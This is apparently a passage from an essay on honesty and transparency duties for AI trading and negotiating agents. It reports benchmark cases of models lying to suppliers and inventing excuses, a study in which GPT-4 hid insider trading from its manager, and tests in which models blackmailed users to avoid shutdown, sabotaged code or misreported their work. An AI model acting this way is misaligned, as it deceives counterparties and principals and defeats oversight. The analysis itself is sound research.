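Something close to this negotiation took place in December 2025 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards.

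One agent selling a folding bike said it was about ten years old and needed some work. The buyer's agent used the bike's tyres and latch to argue for a lower price, and they settled at $65. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which a smaller model represented some of the sellers, and in one of them the same bike went to the same buyer for $38. A single bike proves little, but the better negotiator got a much higher price despite admitting that the bike needed work.

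Other agents said things that weren't true. One, which an employee had asked to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, told the bike's seller that it had walked until its boots had holes in them. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that this agent was playing the part of a person online.

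The cowboy's boots are not a false assertion, because nobody would take them for a fact about the buyer. But a colleague could easily believe the claim about moving house, which the agent had no basis for making, so that claim is a false assertion. It did no obvious harm, but an agent that invents an excuse could also invent a defect-free history for a bike.

### Lies to suppliers

Much of the evidence on lying for profit comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings. Each language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

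In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that all three models lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for a soda after the supplier refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

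Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match $2.45. Shortly afterwards, it told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. Grok lied to that supplier by presenting the price it had asked for as the wholesaler's actual price. The earlier request was ordinary bargaining, because Grok wasn't stating what anyone charged.

Older models behaved similarly. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought only from them, though it had ordered from the supplier's competitors. It got a 40% price cut. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the same model also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

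These lies paid off in the deals where the models told them. Whether lying pays over a whole year is less clear:

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Lies to suppliers observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Andon Labs counted no lies by the highest earner. But the models in the table differ in many other ways, so it can't show how honesty affects earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that stopped telling its predecessors' lies about refunds and also performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a competing distributor with lower prices, yet finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. A fair test would run the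 same model with and without permission to lie.

A duty of honesty doesn't cover every failure to give a refund. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. An agent that promises a refund it doesn't plan to send is lying, but one that ignores a complaint isn't, though it may be acting unfairly or breaching a contract.

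The simulation may have loosened the models' standards. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It might treat real customers better, though a model that mistook a real deployment for a simulation could apply the same reasoning to them. The Arena also puts models under heavy pressure. A summary titled *Andon Labs* quotes the instructions given to Claude Mythos Preview, under which "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating".

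### When a trader also posts in public

An agent can deceive the public even if no part of it has beliefs about what is true. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning trader control of a language model. A conference paper, *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, followed in November 2025.

About every 30 seconds, the trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a mood between −1 (extremely negative) and 1 (extremely positive). A small language model, Llama 3.2, then wrote a social media post in that mood about recent orders. A second program, the follower, read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both traded in a replay of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. The trader's only reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and Byrd did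 not instruct it to mislead anyone.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the trader could post and 180 in which it couldn't. Posting raised its average profit by 50%, from about $533 to about $803, and raised profits for seven of the nine assets.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. Profits varied by well over $1,000 between trials for most assets. If the trials were independent, chance would typically shift the $270 difference by about $200 either way, though the true error may be smaller because both sets of trials presumably used the same trading days. The follower lost only about $2.50 more per trial, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, whose owners could not react. Byrd also measured these profits on the hour of data the trader had trained on. When the trader worked alone, its average profit fell from over $500 on that hour to about $20 on later data.

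For a duty of honesty, the system's design matters more than the size of its profit. The trader had no information about what its mood setting meant, and the language model only followed its prompt, so neither part lied in the ordinary sense. Yet the trader selected the enthusiasm in the posts because it was profitable, and one post described a rapid sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened. A rule against saying what one believes to be false would cover neither the enthusiasm nor the invented sale. Requiring the whole system to state only what its records support would prohibit the invented sale.

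It would not cover the mood, because a mood is an opinion. Opinions need a separate rule, which could require them to be consistent with the forecast the agent trades on. An agent that expects a share to fall could not then post enthusiastically about it. The forecast has to exclude the effect of the post itself, or an agent could justify any enthusiasm by predicting that readers would act on it. This is the comparison used in the profit-source test, applied to a post instead of an order.

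Checking whether agents follow such a rule requires a single record of their posts and trades. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) studied a simulated market where agents with assigned roles followed a script to launch an asset, promote it and sell out. An automated gate screened their transactions but not their messages. It intervened most strongly on suspected pump-and-dumps, but let through most of the events it categorised. The researchers could see some of the relations between events only when they linked the agents' messages to their account activity.

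### Honesty to the principal

In the best-known experiment on lying to a principal, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an autonomous stock trader at a fictional firm (*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, 2023). The firm was doing badly, and a manager pressed the agent for better results. The agent knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and a colleague then gave it an inside tip about a merger.

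GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway. In its private notes it acknowledged that the tip was the reason, but in its report to the manager it gave other reasons, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said it had not. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The experiment is evidence that an agent can behave this way, but GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models do.

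Later tests found related failures in much newer models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had already found, in tests a year earlier, that models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Their *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. Sabotage and mislabelling can both leave a principal with a false idea of the work done. These case studies do not measure how often a trading agent would misreport a trade.

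An agent can be candid with its principal while deceiving everybody else. In the vending tests, Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had written a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. A principal who read those notes would have learned what the agent was doing. GPT-4 was similarly frank in its private notes. These cases are a good reason to require an agent to record its reasons before it trades and to let its principal read the record. The record would not be conclusive, because an agent may write down a reason that did not drive its decision.

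The duty to the principal should also be stricter. An agent may refuse to tell a buyer the seller's minimum price because that information belongs to the seller. But an agent has no such grounds for refusing to tell its own principal why it bought something.

### Will dishonest agents exploit an honest one?

A principal might accept all this in theory and still worry that an honest agent will lose to agents that lie. Part of this worry comes from confusing honesty with trusting others. Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and it bought soda at $2.40 a can. Checking would have prevented both mistakes, while lying would not have helped.

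An honest agent may doubt everything it hears, ask for proof, get a second quote and reveal nothing about its own limits. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the vending benchmark includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the agent. GPT-6 Astra still earned the most without lying to them. Firms can test for gullibility separately. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) introduces an open-source simulated market from Microsoft in which agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade. One purpose of the market is to measure how vulnerable these agents are to manipulation.

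The rest of the worry is justified, because an honest agent will sometimes pay more than competitors that lie successfully. Opus 5.5's invented quote may have saved it $0.35 a can, and an honest buyer would have had to find a real quote or do without the discount. Tougher bargaining may not make up the difference. Anthropic found that employees who told their agents to negotiate aggressively got no significantly better prices after accounting for their higher asking prices. Sellers with a more capable model did earn more, by an average of $2.68 for the same item.

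An honest agent can recover some of the money it loses by not lying if counterparties learn to believe it. In the lens example, a liar's claimed rival bids are worth nothing once buyers stop believing them, but an honest agent with a real offer can still use it to get 500. This requires repeated dealings or some means of proof, such as forwarding the actual quote with the supplier's permission. In a one-off sale between anonymous agents, the liar may keep the gain. The duty of honesty then costs the principal money, as a ban on theft would, and the principal should know that before adopting it.

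Self-defence is a weak excuse for lying to a liar. Under Carson's principle, the lie would have to be necessary, but an agent that suspects it is being lied to can almost always refuse, verify or leave. An agent can also be wrong about who is lying. If two honest agents were each allowed to lie to suspected liars, one misremembered price could lead both to start lying.

### A draft duty

Andon Labs' test for lies is fair to a model that has made a mistake, but it is too lenient as a rule of conduct, because it excuses a confident claim made without any information. The draft requires support for every factual claim instead. It covers everything the agent says to counterparties, to the public and to its principal:

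1. The agent states as fact only what its records support, and it keeps a link from each statement to the record. It labels estimates as estimates.
2. The agent does not use true statements to suggest something false. If a statement would serve no purpose once the listener knew the facts, the agent does not make it.
3. When a counterparty asks a direct question, the agent either answers without a misleading omission or says that it will not answer. The principal lists in advance the subjects it will not discuss, and the agent declines those questions whatever the true answer is.
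4. The principal tells the agent about any known defects in what it sells. An agent without that information does not vouch for the goods.
5. Any opinion the agent publishes about an asset matches the forecast on which it trades, leaving out the effect of publication.
6. The agent makes only promises that it plans to keep. It records each one, and it tells the other party promptly if it can no longer keep it.
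7. The agent reports to its principal every trade, the reason it recorded beforehand and any information that prompted it, including information it should not have used. It answers all of the principal's questions about its conduct.
8. If the agent discovers that it has said something false, it corrects the statement to everyone it can reach who received it.
9. These rules bind the whole system, including any separate program that writes its messages, and they still apply when the other side lies.

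## Stating a duty of transparency

An agent can meet the duty of honesty while declining questions and staying silent about matters nobody raises. A duty of transparency specifies which facts it must volunteer, to whom and when. For example, the agent selling the photographer's lens should pass every offer on to the owner, but it need not tell a buyer that the owner would accept 450.

The faulty autofocus is a harder case. The agent should probably mention the fault even if the buyer never asks about defects, because the buyer can't see it in a photograph and the owner gains from silence only by charging for something the lens doesn't do. EU law holds businesses to a similar standard when they sell to consumers, prohibiting misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics (European Commission, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*,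 2026).

Suppose the buyer's agent has searched old catalogues and found that the lens is a rare version worth 900. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in 1978 that people should be free to keep quiet about information they made a deliberate effort to acquire, since otherwise they would stop looking for it. Under his argument, the buyer's agent may keep quiet, and so may a fund that has researched a share. The argument doesn't cover the owner, who learned about the autofocus just by using the lens.

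### Telling people that they face a machine

A person who haggles with an agent has good reason to want to know what it is. The agent doesn't get tired, it may be running the same negotiation with a thousand other people, and its claims of hardship aren't evidence that anyone is in hardship. Some people will bargain harder once they know, or walk away. The principal then loses only an advantage that depended on the other person being mistaken about the agent.

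In the EU this disclosure has been a legal duty since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. A grace period until 2 December 2026 applies only to the separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and only for systems already on the market.

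The guidelines require an agent that negotiates, concludes contracts or makes purchases to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If its provider can't tell in advance whether it will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The notice must come by the first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, though financial advice may call for reminders. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count as notice, nor does calling the agent an "assistant". The agent must also answer truthfully when someone asks what it is.

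The guidelines are not binding, and they seem to go further than the Act. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* observes that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines cover agents merely capable of it. The duty to name the principal is also hard to find in Article 50(1), which mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Naming the principal can be expensive. If a dealer learns that an agent is buying for a museum that needs one more painting to complete a set, the dealer will raise the price. Human agents have long bought things for clients they don't name. It may therefore be enough for a machine to say that it acts for someone else and to name the person responsible for the deal before anyone commits to it.

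An agent that sends anonymous orders to an exchange presumably needs no label. The guidelines exclude calls between machines whose output isn't meant to reach a person, though Lexgo notes that the duty still applies if such a call is part of a chain that ends with a person. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reaches much the same result in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). AI trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act, and Article 50 applies only if the system is intended to deal directly with people. Leaving these orders unlabelled seems right, because traders on an order book rely on a binding price and quantity, not on the character of whoever posted the order. ESMA also says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so traders would learn little from a label on each order.

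American law is narrower. A California statute in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage a sale. Because the statute requires intent, an owner who never thought about whether people would know they were dealing with a bot might break the European rule without breaking the Californian one.

### What the agent owes its principal

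The principal is entitled to almost full disclosure from the agent, since the agent trades with the principal's money and has no secrets of its own to protect. Before it starts trading, the agent should state its goal, the limits on what it may do, and who else gains from its trades.

That last item matters most when a broker supplies the agent. In the contests Bloomberg reported, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. If each trade had been for $1,000 and had cost the customer 0.05%, a customer with a $10,000 account would have paid $79 for the first model's trades and $709 for the second's. A broker that earns money on every order therefore has a reason to offer the busier model, and a customer who knows this can ask for a cap on trades.

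Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent should disclose itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. This includes cases where the agent relies on another AI system's output, and disclosure is more useful there, since someone who has just set up an agent hardly needs to be told that it is a machine. If an agent buys a share because another company's model recommended it, the customer should know that, if only because the other company may own the share.

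The substantive duties are older and fall on firms. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires investment firms to manage conflicts of interest, disclose those they can't adequately prevent from harming clients, and report to clients on the services they provide. In the US, investment advisers must disclose their material conflicts, and brokers must confirm each trade in writing and state whether they acted for the customer or traded on their own account. A hobbyist who builds an agent at home has no adviser who owes them these duties, so the agent itself has to do the reporting.

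More reporting can also leave a principal knowing less, because nobody will read 1,418 explanations. The agent should put breaches, unusual losses and any use of forbidden information at the top of its report and keep the routine trades in a record that the principal can search.

### What exchanges and supervisors can see

Supervisors need far more detail than counterparties do, and they can receive it without passing it on to competitors. Under MiFID II, firms must tell their regulator and the trading venue that they use algorithms. According to a summary by Citibank, regulators can then demand information about a firm's strategies, trading limits and compliance controls, and high-frequency firms must keep time-sequenced records of every order, including cancelled ones.

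The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. Among other things, a firm must:

- be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, responsible for every order it sends;
- record each material change to its trading software, with the date, the nature of the change, who made it and who approved it;
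- test its algorithms away from the live market, and validate them every year;
- monitor all its trading for signs of manipulation, with alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if part of the process is manual;
- if it trades at high frequency, record each order immediately and keep the record for five years.

Most of this information stays with the firm until a supervisor asks for it. This keeps supervisors' workload manageable but makes them depend heavily on the quality of the original record. RTS 6 sets out 28 fields for recording a high-frequency firm's decision to deal, including a code for the person or algorithm that made it, but no field for the reason. An examiner who suspects layering can use these fields to find out which algorithm offered 20,000 shares, but not whether the offer was meant to be filled.

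The code is also less informative when the agent learns. An algorithm that updates itself after each trade may carry the same code on Monday and Friday but behave differently. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. An order record should therefore identify the exact version of the agent, and the firm should keep a copy of that version.

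The US has comparable rules, issued by several bodies. Since 2010, the SEC's Market Access Rule has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to control the orders that pass through their systems. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that follows each order in shares and options from origin to execution or cancellation. Since 2017, anyone at a FINRA member firm who is primarily responsible for designing trading algorithms for shares has also had to register with FINRA.

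In 2015 the CFTC tried to go further by proposing that firms trading futures by algorithm keep their source code ready for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

The disputed access to source code might not have helped supervisors much with agents that learn. A Q-learning agent's code is a textbook formula, and everything distinctive about its behaviour is in its table of values. Supervisors would learn more by running the trained agent in a simulated market. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, likewise recommends that supervisors of market conduct concentrate on behaviour.

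### Prices the public can trust

The public relies on prices without dealing with the agents that make them. A saver checking the value of a pension doesn't need to know who traded, but does need the price to reflect real supply and demand. Meeting that need doesn't seem to require traders to reveal all their orders, since exchanges let them hide part of an order and dark pools hide orders entirely.

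The fund in the earlier example expects to gain 15,000 by quietly buying 100,000 shares, which it believes are worth 10.20 each, at an average of 10.05. If it had to announce the whole order first, faster traders would buy ahead of it. If they raised the price from 10.00 to 10.05 before the fund began, the fund would then push it to 10.15, pay 10.10 on average and expect to gain only 10,000. If its research cost 12,000, the fund would lose money by doing it and would stop. Compulsory disclosure would then make the price less accurate, because it would stay at 10.00 when it should be higher.

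EU law lets regulators exempt from display both orders that are large for their market and the hidden reserve of an iceberg order, which shows only a small part of its size at a time. On most exchanges the hidden part queues behind visible orders at the same price, so traders who hide part of an order wait longer for that part to trade.

In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991), Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed that a trader with no private information can often trade more cheaply by announcing an order in advance. A pension fund selling shares to pay pensions might do this so that buyers don't fear it knows of bad news. The result supports a right to disclose but not a duty, because an informed trader would lose by doing the same.

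Hidden trading could still make the public price less informative, but Haoxiang Zhu argued in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (2014) that it may do the opposite. Informed traders tend to want the same side of the market at the same time, so many of them would find nobody to trade with in a dark pool. They go to the exchange instead, which makes the public price more informative. Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš tested the effect on Australian data in *Dark Trading and Price Discovery* (2015). Low levels of dark trading did no harm and may have helped, but prices became less informative once it exceeded roughly a tenth of trading by value. They found no such harm from large block trades. A single agent can't judge where that threshold lies in its own market, so regulators should set any limits on dark trading.

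Since 2018 the SEC has required dark pools that trade listed shares to publish their rules and describe how the operator and its affiliates trade in the pool. Users can then see whether they might be trading against the operator or its affiliates, while their own orders remain private.

An agent that writes about assets owes the public more disclosure than one that only trades. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, which the Commission takes to include financial developments. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The posts by Byrd's trading agent might well need this label, but disclosing that the agent traded the shares it was praising would have protected readers better. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, it is manipulation to take a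 position in an asset, publish an opinion about it and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest.

### Agents that can read one another

Transparency between competitors can also do harm by helping them stop competing. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year. They found no good explanation in costs or demand, and concluded that the published prices had probably made it easier for firms to notice when a rival cut its price. Azzutti includes market transparency among the conditions that favour tacit collusion by algorithms.

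In Dou and colleagues' experiments, noise in the price could hide one speculator's large order from the others. If the exchange had published every order with the trader's name, the noise would not have hidden anyone's orders, and the threat of retaliation could have worked in any market.

Agents that can read each other's programs can act as a cartel even if they meet only once. Moshe Tennenholtz showed why in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In the earlier example with two speculators, suppose each submits a program that can inspect the other's before trading. Both submit a program that buys 3,000 shares if the other program is identical to it, and 4,000 otherwise. Each earns 1,800. A speculator that submits anything else faces a rival buying 4,000 and can earn at most 1,600, so neither gains by switching. This requires no agreement or later punishment.

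If cooperation depends on an exact match, one changed character ends it. Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues avoided this problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, even if the two are written differently. These results concern idealised programs. A language model's weights can't be read this way, and nobody has shown that trading agents on a real exchange collude by inspecting each other. But two language-model agents could easily exchange their written instructions, and if each could verify that the other's were genuine, their situation would be close to Tennenholtz's.

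A duty of transparency therefore also needs to prohibit giving competitors information about strategies or unfilled orders that the market doesn't publish. The prohibition needn't cover showing strategies to a supervisor, who doesn't trade.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring that trading algorithms be explainable and that firms be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. When a scripted program makes a trade, the firm can point to the rule that triggered it. A language-model agent can write a fluent explanation of any trade, but that explanation, though easier to read than a rule, is much less reliable.

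An order record is factual, and a firm can't quietly change the price or the time in it because the exchange has its own copy. The messages and data that the agent received before the order are also factual records if the system saves them automatically. But the agent writes its own stated reason, which may be incomplete or wrong even if the agent has no motive to lie. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that explanations can make a system easier to audit, but can also lead people to trust it too much when the explanations don't match what it did.

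In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint about the answer and then with one. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may mention such hints more often, but the experiment shows that a detailed chain of reasoning can leave out the consideration that decided the answer.

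The same method works on trades. Suppose an agent bought shares in a company and gave good earnings as its reason, but the saved inputs show that it had also received a tip about a merger. An examiner runs the agent 100 times with both messages and 100 times without the tip. If it buys 80 times in the first set and 15 times in the second, the tip caused most of the purchases, even though the agent cited earnings. The test requires the saved inputs and the same version of the agent, so those records are more useful than any explanation the agent gives.

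Stated reasons are still worth collecting if the agent writes them down before it trades, because an examiner can then compare them with what it does. For example, an agent might record that it wants to sell 20,000 shares at 10.02, then cancel the order just after buying, and do this 200 times a day.

The record also has to be protected from people who might want to change it. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every code that follows. If an outside party such as an exchange holds a copy of the latest code, the altered log will no longer match it.

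### A draft duty

The draft bases each disclosure on who can use the fact and who could misuse it. It allows a principal to stay anonymous during a negotiation but not once there is a contract. This falls short of the Commission's guidelines, so an agent that deals with people in the EU should name its principal at the start. The row on other traders sets a maximum for disclosure, for the benefit of both the principal and the market.

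| Audience | What the agent reveals | When |
|---|---|---|
| People it deals with directly | That it is an AI agent acting for someone else | In its first message, and whenever anyone asks |
| People about to make a contract with it | Who answers for the deal, and any known defect they could not easily discover | Before either side commits |
| Its principal, in advance | Its goal and limits, the models and data it relies on, and anyone else who gains when it trades | Before the first trade, and before any change takes effect |
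| Its principal, afterwards | Every trade with its cost and recorded reason, with breaches and unusual losses at the top | Breaches immediately, the rest daily |
| The exchange | Codes for the agent, its exact version and the person responsible | With every order, or at registration if the exchange's order format has no room for them |
| Supervisors | Orders, inputs, reasons written before trading, changes and test results, plus access to the same version of the agent for testing | On request, for at least five years |
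| Readers of anything it publishes about an asset | That AI wrote it, and what position the principal holds | In the publication itself |
| Other traders | Only what the market's rules require or what it announces to everyone, and never its strategy | When it places the order or makes the announcement |

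## Writing the duties as explicit moral rules in an agent

A program can't apply the draft duties on manipulation, honesty and transparency until someone translates them into conditions it can check. The most direct way is to write them into the agent as explicit rules that it consults before each action. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) set out a general design for such an agent in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their paper on asset management, which separates asset policy from market policy, applies the design in a simulated market.

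### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The design builds on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which a program stores three kinds of information. Its beliefs describe the situation, for example that the best offer for a share is 10.00. Its desires are its goals, such as holding 1,000 more shares. Its intentions are the actions it has chosen, such as buying at 10.00. The names come from psychology, but using them doesn't imply that the program feels anything.

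An ordinary BDI agent updates its beliefs and desires from what it observes, then picks an intention that serves a desire. Cointe and colleagues add two checks before that choice: whether an action is good and whether it is right. They separate the two because moral rules can contradict one another. *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) gives the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple. Theft is still bad, but many people would accept it as the right choice unless the orphan could get an apple honestly, so whether an act is right depends on what else the agent could do.

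### From possible actions to the right one

Each action has conditions that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and consequences that follow if it does. The agent sorts the set of all its actions, A, in five steps. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

| Step | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | CE(B, A) = Ac | From its beliefs B, the agent finds the actions whose conditions hold. These are the possible actions. |
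| Desirability | DE(D, A) = Ad | From its desires D, it finds the actions that it wants for themselves or for their consequences. |
| Moral evaluation | ME(D, B, A, VS, MR) = Am | From its value supports VS and moral rules MR, it finds the actions that are moral in this situation. |
| Ethical evaluation | EE(Ad, Ac, Am, P) = E | It tests the actions against each of its ethical principles P and records every result as true or false. |
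| Judgment | J(E, ≻) = Ar | Using its order of preference ≻ among the principles, it selects the right actions. |

A value support connects an action to a moral value:

⟨⟨a, w⟩, v⟩

This means that doing a in situation w promotes the value v. The situation is a set of beliefs and desires. Cointe and colleagues give an example for a cautious investor:

⟨⟨buy(α), {Bel(V ≥ Vlimit)}⟩, ¬carefulness⟩

In words, buying any asset α while believing that volatility V has reached a set limit goes against carefulness.

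A moral rule then attaches a verdict:

⟨w, ⟨a, v⟩, m⟩

A moral rule ⟨w, ⟨a, v⟩, m⟩ assigns the verdict m to doing a, or to acting in line with the value v, in situation w. The verdict can be moral, immoral or amoral (neither), or come from a finer scale. An underscore marks a blank slot. For example, ⟨Bel(sector(α, medicine)), ⟨buy(α), _⟩, moral⟩ means that buying an asset is moral if the agent believes it belongs to the medical sector.

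An ethical principle is a test that an action passes or fails. Cointe and colleagues gave their trading agents three, in this order of preference:

1. The action is possible, desired and moral, and not immoral.
2. The action is possible and desired, and not immoral.
3. The action is possible and moral, not immoral, and not undesired.

"Moral, and not immoral" states two conditions, because an action can be moral under one rule and immoral under another. The agent prefers an action that satisfies the highest-ranked principle, and uses the lower-ranked ones to break ties.

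Cointe and colleagues use a case that Benjamin Constant raised against Kant to show how the order works. B is hiding somebody from a killer, and the killer asks B where that person is. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B also wants to avoid trouble with the killer. B ranks the doctrine of double effect highest. It allows an act with a bad side effect only if the act itself isn't bad, the harm is neither intended nor a means to the good, and there is a serious enough reason to accept the harm. B's second principle is against anything that a moral rule forbids, and the last is in favour of anything that a rule or desire supports.

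| B's answer | Double effect | No rule forbids it | A rule or desire supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Lies | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Refuses to answer | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Refusing ranks first, and the duty of honesty does permit open refusal. But it is strange that giving someone up to a killer passes the highest test, since B has no reason serious enough to do it. Without the tie-break, telling the truth would have counted as equally right. The program can't detect the problem because it has only the passes and fails produced by somebody's encoding of the doctrine.

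### The 2016 simulation

Cointe and colleagues tested the design in a simulated share market with an order book, where agents could buy, sell or cancel. Three types of agent took part:

- Ten agents for each asset placed random orders, to imitate the noise of a real market.
- Eight agents traded only for profit. They bought a share when its average price over the last 20 minutes was above its average over the last 40, and sold it otherwise. When the price strayed more than two standard deviations from the 20-minute average, they did the opposite.
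- Two ethical agents used the same strategy to decide which trades were desirable, then applied their moral rules and principles.

Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros.

The ethical agents' rules were about the environment. The agents believed that the French energy company EDF produces nuclear power and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has an FSC label, an environmental certification. Trading a company with that label supported the value of environmental reporting, so trading Legrand was moral. Trading a nuclear producer supported the fight against climate change but went against promoting renewable energy, so trading EDF was both moral and immoral.

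All three principles exclude immoral actions, so the ethical agent whose portfolio Cointe and colleagues published never traded EDF. It traded Legrand the most, and traded other shares when doing so was desirable and no moral trade was possible.

The rule made selling EDF shares as immoral as buying them. An ethical agent that started with EDF shares therefore had to keep them, even though an investor who objects to nuclear power would presumably want to sell them.

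This single small simulation shows that a few explicit rules can steer what an agent trades, but it provides no evidence on whether they can steer how it trades. Cointe and colleagues sketch one rule on how to trade. A sale would be immoral if it were larger than all the bids waiting between the current price and a level 5% below the moving average combined, presumably because such a sale would push the price down sharply. The simulated agents had no such rule and could cancel orders freely.

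### Three rules on the manner of trading

Rules about how an agent trades can be written in the same notation. The three rules below forbid an agent to post an order it plans to cancel, to trade with itself, or to make a false statement. They are illustrations that Cointe and colleagues neither wrote nor tested.

To apply the ban on planned cancellations, the agent has to copy the later steps of its plan into its beliefs before it judges the first step. If it plans to post a sell order o, buy shares and then withdraw o, it gains the belief planned(cancel(o)). Cointe and colleagues' design needs this addition because their agent judges one action at a time, and the situation in a rule can contain beliefs and desires but not intentions. An offer to sell 20,000 shares looks harmless if the agent judges it without the rest of the plan.

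| Value support | In words |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨post(o), {Bel(planned(cancel(o)))}⟩, ¬fairness⟩ | Posting an order while planning to cancel it goes against fairness. |
| ⟨⟨post(o), {Bel(matches(o, q)), Bel(own(q))}⟩, ¬fairness⟩ | Posting an order that would trade with another order q goes against fairness if q belongs to the agent or its principal. |
| ⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {Bel(unsupported(φ))}⟩, ¬honesty⟩ | Telling anyone, α, something, φ, that the agent's records don't support goes against honesty. |

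Cointe and colleagues encode honesty as ⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩, which means that an agent promotes honesty by saying what it believes. This encoding gives credit for sincere statements but doesn't forbid false ones, so the version here is a prohibition. Like the draft duty of honesty, the prohibition also covers confident claims that the agent has made up.

Two moral rules turn these value supports into prohibitions:

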